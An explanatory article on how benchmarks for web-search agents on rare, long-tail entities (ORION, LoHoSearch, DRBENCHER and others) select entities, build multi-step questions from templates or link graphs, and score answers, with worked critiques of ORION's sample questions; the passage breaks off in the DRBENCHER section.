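# Testing web-search agents on rare entities: how the benchmarks are built and what low accuracy shows

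## Web-search agents and the tests built for them

A web-search agent is a language model that plans searches, reads web pages and answers from what it finds. Some researchers call it a web-augmented reasoning agent. A language model without such tools can draw only on the text the user supplies and on its parameters, the numerical values set during training. Several companies sell web-search agents, often under the label "deep research". *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on how to train these agents, lists OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research, Gemini Deep Research and Kimi-Researcher among the commercial systems.

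Researchers test these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded answers. Many of the questions take several steps to answer, and some benchmarks cover only subjects that few people look up. Such a subject is usually called a long-tail entity, meaning a person, place, work or event that gets little attention by some stated measure, such as page views. The term refers to the shape of a popularity graph, where a few famous subjects form a tall peak and the rest form a long, low tail. Agents have often scored poorly on these tests, and it is not obvious how to interpret a poor score.

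### How an agent answers a question

A web-search agent's basic routine is to plan, search, read and answer. *ManuSearch* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the ORION benchmark, gives a small example in which a user asks whether the BBC Philharmonic and the band Torch Song come from the same country.

The agent starts by planning its search. One page may not mention both groups, so it picks a smaller question that a single search could answer, namely where the BBC Philharmonic is based. It sends "BBC Philharmonic location" to a search engine, which returns a list of links with titles and short summaries. Software then fetches the linked pages and strips out the formatting code, and a language model extracts the relevant passages. One of them places the orchestra at MediaCityUK in Salford, England. The agent returns to planning and sees that it still needs Torch Song's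 country of origin. A second round of searching and reading shows that Torch Song was a British electronic act, so the agent answers that yes, both come from the United Kingdom.

Huang and colleagues also write the loop in symbols. Let x be the user's question, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the smaller questions, with a₁, a₂ and so on as the answers the agent found for them. After n rounds the agent holds the record

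Hₙ = {x, (q₁, a₁), …, (qₙ, aₙ)}

and a planner, π, turns that record into either the next smaller question, qₙ₊₁ = π(Hₙ), or a final answer, y = π(Hₙ). The number of rounds is open, so the planner has to settle when to stop. An early mistake also stays in the record and affects every later step, unless the planner catches it and tries that step again. This makes long questions hard even for a fairly reliable agent. If an agent gets each step right nine times in ten, and its errors are independent and never repaired, it will get a four-step question right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

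Huang and colleagues' system uses separate models to plan, search and read, while many other agents use one model for everything. The practice of alternating thought and action owes much to *ReAct* (2022), which expanded the model's set of possible actions from A, such as running a search, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A written thought therefore counts as an action. It doesn't change anything on the web, but it stays in the model's context and influences the next search.

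*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, divides the work slightly differently, into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. Commercial products often end with a long report, but the benchmarks discussed here require a short answer because it is far easier to mark.

### Questions, answers and scores

A multi-hop question is one whose answer needs several facts, found one after another or combined. The Torch Song question combines two facts, which the agent could look up in either order. *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the order matters: who won the Oscar for costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won his for best actor? The agent must find the year of DiCaprio's award before it can search for the designer. He received it in 2016, so the answer is the winner at the 2000 ceremony,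 Lindy Hemming, for *Topsy-Turvy*. Some lists file DiCaprio's award under 2015, the year of the film, and an agent that subtracts sixteen from 2015 and then looks up the ceremony held in 1999 will name the wrong designer.

Multi-hop questions are older than web-search agents. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) collected about 113,000 Wikipedia-based multi-hop questions and marked the sentences that support each answer. These questions rely on a single encyclopedia, whereas an agent on the open web must also work out which sites to look at and which to believe.

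The gold answer is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients. The agent must find the study on the website of the US National Institutes of Health and report how many people enrolled, and the gold answer is 90. If the makers of the test wrote down a wrong answer, an agent that finds the right one loses the point.

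A simple program can check a numeric answer such as 90. Names and phrases are harder to check because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "UK", "Britain" and "United Kingdom". One solution is to list accepted variants in advance. Another is to use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an agent's answer matches the gold answer. The *ORION* team used both. According to the dataset card, the benchmark's answers come with accepted variants such as aliases and synonyms. The judge receives the question, the gold answer and the agent's answer, and returns "True" or "False". It is not given the agent's search history, so a correct guess scores the same as a correct answer found through research.

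An agent's results can vary between runs, so researchers also have to report how many attempts they allowed. Pass@1 is the share of questions solved in one attempt, and pass@N is the share solved in at least one of N attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) made the measure standard in research on programming models, under the name pass@k.

Pass@1 and pass@4 can differ widely. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving each question every time it tries, its expected pass@1 is 20% and its expected pass@4 is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If another agent always solves the same fifth of the questions and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@4 are both 20%. Comparing a score from several attempts with a score from one therefore requires care.

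*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) gave the name "closed-book question answering" to a test in which a model must answer from memory, without documents or search. Researchers can measure the gain from search by testing the same model closed-book and with search, then subtracting the first score from the second. A model that scored 40% with search and 35% without it would have a respectable total but a gain of only five percentage points.

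### Six benchmarks

Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT released GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, in November 2023. Its 466 questions are conceptually simple for people but often tedious to answer, and some come with a file such as an image or a spreadsheet. Krishna and colleagues at Harvard and Google DeepMind introduced FRAMES in 2024. Human annotators wrote its 824 questions, each of which draws on two to fifteen Wikipedia articles.

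OpenAI's BrowseComp, from April 2025, has 1,266 questions about hard-to-find information with short, checkable answers (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *BrowseComp-Plus*). ORION followed in May 2025 with 310 questions about long-tail entities, 170 in Chinese and 140 in English. A language model drafted the questions from fixed reasoning patterns, and human annotators then corrected them.

Two newer benchmarks rely much more on automation. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026), from IBM Research, presents a generator of questions that require an agent to identify an unnamed entity, look up figures about it and calculate with them. Lee and colleagues tested models on 268 questions that had passed human review. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, has 544 questions built from a map of the links between more than seven million Wikipedia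 entities. The researchers chose clues that fit many candidates, so that an agent has many to rule out.

These tests differ in what they measure. ORION and LoHoSearch use a numerical measure of popularity to select obscure entities. GAIA and FRAMES don't use such a measure, and many FRAMES questions are about subjects as familiar as the Oscars.

### Why obscure subjects

Thousands of web pages record who won which Oscar, and a language model has probably trained on many of them. It may therefore answer the DiCaprio question correctly without searching, or run one search to confirm an answer it already has. An LLM judge that sees only the final answer will give full marks either way, so a correct answer about a famous subject is weak evidence that the agent can search.

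There is good evidence that models remember famous subjects better. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that a model's factual accuracy rises with the number of training documents that support the fact. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the effect of popularity on newer models by sorting entities into three groups according to how many statements a database held about each, sampling 200 at random from each group, and comparing what models recalled with what was on record. For GPT-5.4, recall was 0.24 in the least popular group, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.39 in the most popular, which held the top 5% of entities.

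Recall fell clearly as entities became more obscure, but GPT-5.4 still recalled about a quarter of the recorded facts on those at the obscure end, and its statements about them were nearly as accurate as those about famous ones. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model in the same experiment, recalled so little about any entity that popularity hardly mattered. Choosing an obscure subject therefore makes it less likely, but not impossible, that a model can answer from memory.

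*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows how much memory can contribute even on BrowseComp, a test that people find very hard. It gave six recent models BrowseComp questions with all tools switched off and allowed four attempts at each. MiniMax M2.5 still solved 44.5%, and the lowest-scoring model solved 20.4%. These figures are higher than a single attempt would give, because extra attempts help a model that guesses. But search records also suggest that memory plays a large part. On a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, more than half of the search queries started from ideas that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved, so much of the apparent research was an agent checking its own guesses.

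Test makers can also limit the role of memory by using facts newer than the model's training data. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces a benchmark that depends on little-noticed events from the 90 days before it was built, and no model tested on it reached 2% without search. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) also uses recent facts and reports closed-book scores below 11%. But once newer models have trained on these facts, test makers have to write new questions. Obscure subjects tend to limit the role of memory for longer, though they too will become less effective as models grow more knowledgeable.

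*With Argus Eyes* reports that search tools do worse on little-known entities. The weakness is clear in dense retrievers, which compare a query with a document through numerical representations of their meaning. On simple questions about entities, they do much worse than BM25, an older method that matches words, and they succeed mainly on entities that were common in their training data. An agent with a good plan may therefore fail a question about an obscure town because its search tool never finds the right page. Testing agents on rare entities reduces the help they get from memory, but it also makes their scores depend more on the search engine.

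### ORION's claim

ORION is a difficult test of web-search agents on obscure subjects. Huang and colleagues, at Renmin University of China, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the National University of Singapore, used it to compare commercial products with ManuSearch, their own open-source agent. They posted their paper, which is mainly about ManuSearch, in May 2025 and published it that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a major conference on language technology. It is common in the field for a team to test its own agent on a benchmark it built, but this is a reason for some caution in reading the comparison.

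Even leading closed-source systems, whose inner workings are not public, reportedly score under 30% on ORION, although one product scores just above 30% in the paper's larger results table. The low scores may be due to the agents, the questions or the test conditions.

The most obvious explanation for the low scores is that the agents searched poorly. They may have planned badly, missed the right page or misread it. The questions could also account for part of the result. If a gold answer is out of date, or a clue fits two different people, a good agent loses the point. Huang and colleagues also tried their draft questions on assistants such as ChatGPT and made the easy ones harder, so similar systems score low partly because of that selection. Scores also depend on the test conditions. A search engine may not list the one page that holds a fact, a product may run on modest default settings,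 and a judge may reject a correct answer because of its wording.

Huang and colleagues took the result as showing how difficult their questions are. That could well be right, but only if the gold answers are correct and the systems tested could reach the pages they needed, and neither can be determined from a percentage.

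## How rare entities are chosen

Test makers usually choose entities that score low on an existing metric, such as Wikipedia page views. They hope a low score means that a model remembers little about the entity and that an agent will have to search hard for information about it. No metric in common use measures either of these directly, and which entities count as rare often depends on the metric.

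### Measures of rarity

Page views count how often people open an entity's Wikipedia article. They are free to collect and give a fair idea of public interest, but interest changes, so a count means little without its dates. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that views of selected articles in the German, Spanish and French editions fell from 2024, most sharply in Spanish. An entity could therefore look rarer in one year than in another even if people had written just as much about it.

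An entity's incoming-link count is the number of other Wikipedia articles that link to its article. It reflects what editors thought worth mentioning rather than what readers looked up, and it varies between language editions. *WikiLinkGraphs* (2019) ranked articles in several editions by PageRank, a link-based score, and found that countries and cities that matter to speakers of each language ranked near the top. Links also cluster on a minority of subjects. *Web2Wiki* (2025) found that 9% of English Wikipedia's articles receive 80% of the links to it from other websites.

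Another option is to count the language editions of Wikipedia that have an article on the entity. This favours subjects with international reach, since a television presenter famous throughout Hungary may have an article only in Hungarian. A two-sentence entry also counts the same as a long article.

The measure closest to a model's memory is how often the entity appears in the training text. Companies rarely publish that text, and counting takes a lot of computation. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, needed about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores to find the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. They also found that five public text collections ranked questions in a similar order by amount of supporting text, so a public collection may be a reasonable substitute for an unpublished one. Even a perfect count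 would describe only the training data, not what a search engine can find today.

These measures agree only loosely. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views, frequency in a sample of Wikipedia text, and the number of facts in a database that have the entity as their answer. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For example, the sports broadcaster ESPN was the answer to at least 15 facts in the database but appeared only once in the sampled text. A test maker who switched measures would get a noticeably different set of rare entities.

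### Early findings on rarity and memory

Much of the field's thinking about rare entities goes back to two papers from late 2022. In one, Kandpal and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy on a question depends on how much relevant text it trained on. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000.

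That correlation could have had another cause, so the researchers trained a smaller model twice, once on a full text collection and once after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but changed little on those that had lost only a few, because the model trained on the full collection had also answered those poorly.

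Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare entities are harder in themselves by giving human annotators the relevant text. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, probably in part because obscure entities have shorter articles. This suggests that a question about an obscure entity may be fairly easy for a web-search agent once it has the right page.

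Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that each ask for a single fact, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built the questions by putting facts from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, into templates such as "Who was the director of [subject]?" They measured popularity by the subject's monthly page views, partly because OpenAI had not released the text it used to train GPT-3. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the strongest version of GPT-3 scored 19%, only three points more than GPT-NeoX, a much smaller model. In these experiments, larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. *LMEnt* (2025) later reported the same pattern in a set of models built for studying how models learn knowledge.

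Mallen and colleagues then gave each model one paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia with each question. With one of the retrievers they tried, this corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of questions and made a correct answer wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped, but in only 14% of those where it did harm. Retrieval helped most on unpopular subjects, while GPT-3 often did as well or better without it on popular ones. The best system overall retrieved a paragraph only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold. If agents behave similarly, search should help most on rare entities, but only when the search tool finds a good page.

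### What current models recall

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, about a million times as many as a trillion-parameter model, to match people on questions about rare subjects. Models have improved much faster than this forecast implied, and recent ones can answer a surprising number of questions about little-read subjects.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, separately, whether they could recall them. To test storage, they showed the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the surrounding text, using two wordings and both directions (where did Oasis first play, and who first played at that club).

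Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. When it had to answer immediately, however, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting it reason first raised these figures to roughly 83% and 96%. Web-search agents normally reason before they act, so many could probably answer a simple question about a little-read Wikipedia page without searching. Calderon and colleagues caution that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, and that recall may be worse for facts from other sources.

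Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Wikipedia in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They wrote 1,094 questions from web documents that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, choosing facts on which sources disagree. The three models with the most complete answers failed outright on only 2% to 3% of questions. Outright failure was less likely because every question had at least two accepted answers, each supported by an authoritative public source. Still, a model can give a correct answer to a question even when it was written from an obscure document.

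Benchmark questions often describe an entity instead of naming it, which can make recall harder. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) ranked actors by a mixture of page views, number of references and article length, then wrote multiple-choice questions about those in the bottom 10%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got about 78% right when the question gave the actor's name. When a description replaced the name, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Claude.

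Pan and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found no significant difference, probably because their descriptions could be very easy to decode. One describes an Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize, which identifies Mother Teresa almost as surely as her name does. It is much harder for a model to identify a minor actor from one fact, so hiding the name probably makes the biggest difference when the entity is obscure.

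### ORION's rule

Huang and colleagues chose ORION's seed entities, from which they built the questions, from ten domains: music, sports, geography, art, politics, science, games, history, TV shows and business. An entity qualified as long-tail if its total page views fell below the median for its domain. They excluded ambiguous entities, such as those that need a date or place to identify them, and required each entity to have at least three verifiable numerical or temporal attributes, such as a town's population or founding date.

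Requiring checkable attributes makes it easier to write questions with definite answers, but it tends to exclude the rarest entities. A very obscure musician may have no reliable birth date, let alone three checkable numbers. The rule therefore favours entities that are less popular than others in their domain but still well documented.

The median also depends on the list, so even a list of the world's twenty most famous battles would yield ten "long-tail" battles. Huang and colleagues don't state which pool of entities they used, or which period and language edition the page views come from. The edition matters because more than half of ORION's questions are in Chinese, and a subject can be famous in one language and obscure in another.

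They provide a sample of five entities with approximate view counts. The table below roughly converts these counts to monthly views, first assuming that they cover one year and then that they cover ten. Ten years is about the longest period they could have used, because Wikipedia's page-view tool has data only from July 2015.

| Entity | Reported views | Per month, if over one year | Per month, if over ten years |
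|---|---|---|---|
| Werder Bremen 2022–23 squad | 157,951 | 13,200 | 1,300 |
| Battle of Sedan | 343,592 | 28,600 | 2,900 |
| Golden Rooster Awards – Children's Film | 459,392 | 38,300 | 3,800 |
| Jura department | 607,172 | 50,600 | 5,100 |
| NASA Mercury program | 618,448 | 51,500 | 5,200 |

Huang and colleagues contrast these entities with YouTube, which had 42,160,485 views, 68 times as many as the Mercury program. Almost any entity would seem obscure compared with YouTube, so the contrast is weak evidence that these ones are rare.

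PopQA is a better comparison. Researchers often test on a subset of its rarest entities, which *KARLA* (2026) describes as having fewer than 100 views a week, although PopQA counts views by month. Even if the weekly figure is right, the limit is only about 430 views a month. Every entity in ORION's sample is well above that, even assuming its views accumulated over ten years. For the Werder Bremen squad, the ten-year figure must also be too low, because a page about the 2022–23 season could not have had views in 2015.

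*RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides PopQA's entities into long-tail (10 to 100 views), infrequent (100 to 10,000) and frequent (above 10,000). On that scale, all five of ORION's examples would be infrequent if their view counts cover ten years and frequent if they cover one, and none would be long-tail. But the paper uses the term much more loosely for the training data it generated, where anything with fewer than a million monthly views counted as long-tail.

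The examples also look familiar. The Mercury program put the first American in space, and the Battle of Sedan led to the capture of Napoleon III in 1870. Sedan is also an odd choice under the ambiguity rule, because another battle took place there in 1940.

Five entities may not be typical of ORION's 310 questions, and annotators swapped in rarer entities when a draft question proved too easy. But the page-view rule covers only the seed entity, and some of the example questions also involve US presidents or *Time* magazine's Persons of the Year. Given the published evidence, "less famous" is a safer description of ORION's entities than "obscure".

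### Links and language editions in newer benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues used incoming links to choose entities for LoHoSearch. Their map of English Wikipedia has 265 million links, an average of about 35 incoming links per entity. They required every entity used to build a question to have low popularity, not just the starting entity. This is stricter than ORION's approach. Because they counted links across the whole encyclopedia, it is also clear that an entity is rare relative to the rest of English Wikipedia.

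Zhao and colleagues then compared LoHoSearch with BrowseComp, whose questions people wrote by hand. A hidden entity is one that the question doesn't name and the agent has to work out. The hidden entities directly connected to the answer had many more incoming links in BrowseComp than in LoHoSearch. They argue that human question writers tend to pick subjects they already know, and can't judge how popular those subjects are because they have no overview of the whole encyclopedia.

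That is plausible, but the two benchmarks' hidden entities were collected differently. LoHoSearch's came from the map that Zhao and colleagues used to build the questions. BrowseComp has no such record, so they took its hidden entities from agents' successful searches, and for unsolved questions they asked a language model to work backwards from the answer. The model may be more likely to name well-known entities. LoHoSearch's low score is also unsurprising because its makers used the same measure to select entities. The difference in popularity may well be real, but its exact size is uncertain.

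For its geographical questions, DRBENCHER requires each entity to have links to at least 20 Wikimedia sites, which are mostly language editions of Wikipedia. This sets a minimum level of fame, whereas ORION and LoHoSearch set a maximum. It favours places such as Mount Fuji and the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, which are both among the paper's examples. The other four domains start from sources such as company registers and chemical databases, and have no such minimum. The geographical questions are difficult because of the clues and the calculation, rather than because the subject is obscure.

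### Rare entities, rare facts, scarce pages and loose clues

A question about a rare entity can be easy to research. One of ORION's example questions is how many years Pennsylvania had been part of the United States when Robert D. Heaton was born. Few people have heard of Heaton, but the question includes his name, so a single search may well find his birth date. Some facts about rare entities are also easy to guess. Mallen and colleagues found that models did well on questions about which country something is in, regardless of the subject's popularity, probably because names often indicate the country.

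A fact can be rare even when the entity is famous. Most people who look up Mother Teresa's birthday will find August 26, 1910, but Pan and colleagues also found sources that give August 27. Page views, links and language editions measure how well known the entity is, so they can't be used to identify rare facts about it. Counting mentions of the entity in training text has the same limitation. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how often a question's subject and answer appeared together. When they looked only at questions where the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer predicted accuracy.

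Scarce web pages are a separate problem, and they affect searching more than remembering. A popular football club's attendance figures from the 1920s might survive on a single page, while a little-known village's population might be listed on dozens of statistics sites. The apparent difficulty of rare entities also depends partly on the search tool, and can change when the tool improves. On PopQA's rarest entities, Zhang and colleagues found that BM25 returned a passage containing the answer among its top ten results for 62.6% of questions, against 52.3% for the dense retriever Contriever. A version of Contriever with extra training on selected examples reached 74.5%.

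Finally, a clue may fit many candidates. The number of candidates that fit is called the clue's search space. One LoHoSearch question asks for a person who toured with a musical group that released an album in the early 2010s. Thousands of groups fit that description, so an agent has to combine it with other clues and rule out many wrong answers, even if the person is well known. When Zhao and colleagues compared entities of similar popularity, they found much larger search spaces in LoHoSearch than in BrowseComp. Two benchmarks can therefore use equally obscure entities but require very different amounts of searching.

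## How templates turn facts into multi-step questions

After choosing an entity, test makers turn facts about it into a question that takes several steps to answer. Many use templates. A template is a fixed reasoning pattern, such as "how many years passed between event A and event B?", that a person or a language model fills in with entities and facts. One template can yield hundreds of questions, and the answer to each follows from the facts by a set procedure. But a template that works well with one set of facts can produce a trivial or ambiguous question with another.

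### ORION's five patterns

Huang and colleagues defined five patterns for ORION and published an example of each. The table below paraphrases them.

| Pattern | What the agent has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical computation | Do arithmetic on numerical facts | Of the tech industry figures whom *Time* magazine named Person of the Year between 2000 and 2010, which one has an odd birth year and was chosen at an age whose square root is nearest to a whole number? |
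| Temporal constraint | Work out a duration or put events in order | How long had Pennsylvania been part of the United States when Robert D. Heaton was born? |
| Fact constraint | Find an entity that meets more than two conditions | Which US president signed climate-related legislation and was born 40 to 50 years before Halley's Comet last returned? |
| Statistical reasoning | Compare or count the members of a limited set | How many UK heirs died aged over 80 between 1707 and 2025? |
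| Scenario reasoning | Use real facts to settle an imaginary case | If the height of "Aurora Lab" in metres is the first three digits of the speed of light plus 200, where would it rank among the world's tallest buildings in 2024? |

A language model drafted the questions from these patterns and the seed entities. The paper includes the prompts for its search agent and its judge but not the one that produced the questions, so readers know this step only in outline. Each seed entity needed at least three checkable numbers or dates because most of the patterns need something to count, compare or subtract.

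This invented example combines the patterns using three of ORION's published seed entities. The Jura department in France dates from 1790 and the Battle of Sedan from 1870. The temporal pattern turns these dates into a question about how old the department was when the battle took place (80 years). NASA's Mercury program made six crewed flights, so the numerical pattern can add a step that multiplies 80 by 6. The scenario pattern can then turn the result into the height of an imaginary 480-metre tower, and the question becomes where that tower would rank by height. Each extension adds only a few words, and a language model could keep adding them indefinitely.

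According to the paper's breakdown, 11.6% of ORION's questions need one reasoning operation, 45.3% need two, 37.6% need three and 5.5% need four. The main text reports that more than 85% involve "more than two" patterns and more than 43% involve "more than three". These figures match the breakdown only if the quoted phrases mean "two or more" and "three or more", so fewer than half of the questions need three or more operations.

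Huang and colleagues treat the number of operations in a question as a measure of its complexity. When a draft question was too easy, annotators could add another operation. This makes sense only if an added operation usually makes a question harder.

### Four published examples, worked through

Huang and colleagues list the sample questions in their paper without answers, so the workings below are not theirs and use facts from Wikipedia. They leave out the question about UK heirs because its answer depends on whether "heirs" means only heirs apparent to the throne or also heirs presumptive, whom a later birth can displace.

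*Time* chose twelve named people as Person of the Year between 2000 and 2010, and only three have an obvious connection to the tech industry. Bill and Melinda Gates shared the title with the singer Bono in 2005, and Mark Zuckerberg received it in 2010. Bill Gates was born in 1955, Melinda Gates in 1964 and Zuckerberg in 1984. Only Bill Gates appears to fit the clue about an odd birth year, so an agent can identify him without calculating any square roots.

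The square-root condition would also have been enough without the birth year. The three winners were 50, 41 and 26 when *Time* chose them, and the square roots of those ages are about 7.07, 6.40 and 5.10. Bill Gates's, 7.07, is the closest to a whole number. Either condition alone therefore gives the answer, although the question seems to require both and some arithmetic. All three candidates are also famous.

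The question about Robert D. Heaton, a congressman born on July 1, 1873, has the opposite problem. Pennsylvania declared independence with the other colonies in July 1776 and ratified the US Constitution in December 1787. Subtracting those years from 1873 gives 97 and 86. Counting only completed years gives 96 and 85, because Heaton was born three days before the anniversary of the Declaration of Independence and several months before the anniversary of ratification.

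The intended answer is probably 86, since reference works usually give 1787 as the year Pennsylvania joined the Union. An agent that answers 97 has found the right birth date but counted from 1776, a reasonable date for the start of the United States. It will still be marked wrong unless the annotators listed 97 as an accepted answer.

Halley's Comet last passed closest to the Sun in February 1986. Subtracting 40 and 50 from 1986 gives birth years from 1936 to 1946. Four presidents were born in those years: Joe Biden in 1942, and Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Donald Trump in 1946. With exact dates, the range ends in February 1946, so only Biden qualifies, because the other three were born between June and August of that year.

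The condition about climate legislation is unnecessary if the exact dates apply. If only the years count, it has to separate four candidates, and it does so badly. Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the most obvious match, but "climate-related" could also describe the law Trump signed in 2020 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, or the energy law Bush signed in 2007, which raised fuel-economy standards.

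The Aurora Lab example uses the speed of light, 299,792,458 metres per second, to give a height of 299 + 200 = 499 metres. An agent that rounds the speed to 300 million gets 500 metres but the same rank, because no completed building on the standard list is between 492 and 508 metres tall.

Aurora Lab's rank depends on the list used. At the end of 2024, eleven completed buildings were taller than 499 metres, measured to their architectural tops, which would make Aurora Lab twelfth. If antennas count, the Willis Tower in Chicago rises from 442 to 527 metres and Aurora Lab drops to thirteenth. A list compiled early in 2024 might omit the Merdeka tower in Kuala Lumpur, which some sources date to 2023 and others to 2024. Aurora Lab would then be eleventh.

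### When another operation makes a question harder

Adding an operation does not always make a question harder. A condition makes a search harder only if the agent needs it to rule something out, and a calculation adds difficulty only if the agent could plausibly get it wrong. The square root in the *Time* question and the speed of light in the Aurora Lab question add words but almost no work. Both questions also state most of the steps, so the agent has little planning to do.

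Extra operations can also add ambiguity, because each may depend on a term with more than one reasonable meaning, such as "part of the U.S." or "tallest". If a question involves k independent choices of meaning, each with two options, it can have up to 2ᵏ defensible answers. The Heaton question has two possible starting dates and two ways of counting years, so it has four answers. An agent that picked one at random would be right a quarter of the time, even if its research were perfect.

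Ambiguity and difficulty both lower an agent's score, so a test maker can mistake one for the other. Clearer wording would fix most of these problems. For example, the Heaton question could specify the ratification of the Constitution and ask for completed years. The four examples may not be typical of ORION's 310 questions, but they show that the patterns don't prevent redundant conditions or multiple answers, so test makers have to guard against these separately.

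### LoHoSearch: choosing clues from a graph

Zhao and colleagues checked for redundant and ambiguous clues before writing any questions. They treated English Wikipedia as a graph of 7.62 million entities, connected by one-way links between articles. They took each entity's type, such as album or city, from Wikidata.

They then defined the search space of a link from entity A to entity B:

S(A → B) = {e : type(e) = type(A), and e links to B}

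The search space is the set of all entities that have the same type as A and link to B. If A is an album and B is a record producer, it contains every album whose article links to that producer.

The size of this set is only an estimate of how many entities fit the clue's final wording. A link from an album's article to a producer counts whether he worked on the album or only praised it. The set also misses albums he worked on if their articles don't link to him.

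Just over half of the questions, 282 of 544, have a tree structure. The answer links to three intermediate entities, each of which links to one or two more. Zhao and colleagues accepted a set of three links from the answer only if it met these conditions:

- Each link has a search space of more than three entities.
- Any two search spaces have more than one entity in common, so every clue is needed.
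- All three search spaces have only the answer in common.

Suppose an agent has to identify a novelist from three clues. The names and clues in this example are invented.

| Clue | Novelists who fit |
|---|---|
| Taught at a certain school | Adler, Brandt, Costa, Dahl |
| Wrote for a certain magazine | Adler, Brandt, Evans, Fischer |
| Lived in a certain village | Adler, Costa, Evans, Grant |

The school and magazine clues fit both Adler and Brandt, the school and village clues fit both Adler and Costa, and the magazine and village clues fit both Adler and Evans. Only all three clues together identify Adler. ORION's *Time* question would fail this test, because Bill Gates is still the only answer if either the birth year or the square root is removed.

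The rule makes every clue logically necessary, but an agent can still guess. An agent that uses only the first two clues has a 50% chance of naming Adler.

The intermediate entities need similar treatment, because an agent that could identify the magazine immediately could skip part of the search. The clues to each intermediate entity must therefore fit at least one other entity. But a different magazine that fits the clues might lead to a different novelist, so Zhao and colleagues rejected trees in which such a substitute, combined with the other intermediate entities, identified a single answer. Taken literally, this rule would still allow a substitute that led to two or more novelists, each a rival answer, though later checks on the finished questions may catch such cases.

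The remaining 262 questions use a denser structure. Starting from an obscure answer, a program adds well-connected entities until there are ten, favouring links with large search spaces. A tree of ten entities would have nine links, but these structures have 12.5 on average. The extra links connect entities across the structure, so an agent can't easily solve one branch at a time. A candidate for a music festival, for instance, may have to fit with the candidates for a band, a genre and a performer. The program then searches the full graph for another set of entities with the same types and links, to test whether the answer is unique.

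Zhao and colleagues argue that this added structure makes questions harder even apart from the size of the search space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the models they tested, solved 8.0% of the denser questions and 11.9% of the tree questions. This result is consistent with their argument, but a difference this small on fewer than 300 questions of each kind could be due to chance.

Once the program has chosen a structure, a language model writes a vague description of each link, using the source entity's article. An automated check tests the descriptions singly and in combination, and rejects those that a search engine or a language model can easily resolve. The model then combines the descriptions into a question without naming the entities. Another check compares the question with the original structure to make sure nothing was lost, added or distorted.

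The resulting questions can be strange. One asks for an album that includes a track written by someone who shares a name with the winner of an award in the early 2000s. Another clue in the same question is that the producer of some tracks studied a discipline with roughly three traditional methods (social work). The answer is *The Best of No Angels*, a compilation by a German pop group. The clue about the shared name may come from a note warning readers not to confuse the two people, which is a link in the graph but gives almost no information about the songwriter.

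This question may also have a shortcut. It mentions an album by a group formed on a reality television series, and an agent that recognizes the group as No Angels has only a few compilations to check. Each clue may be necessary within the graph, but a model can use knowledge from outside it. Similarly, an answer that is unique within the graph may not be unique outside it. For 29.2% of the questions, human annotators didn't find another answer but couldn't rule one out.

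### DRBENCHER: calculating the answer first

Lee and colleagues wanted questions that require both research and calculation. Their generator calculates the gold answer before a language model writes the question, which avoids errors the model might make if it did the calculation.

The paper uses Mount Fuji as an example. The generator looks up the mountain's elevation in Wikidata and chooses a template that suits the available data. Here the template is a formula for air pressure at a given height:

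p = P₀e^(−Mgh/RT) / 1000

In this formula, h is the elevation, P₀ is the pressure at sea level, M is the molar mass of air, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. The generator runs the formula as code and stores the result, in kilopascals, as the gold answer.

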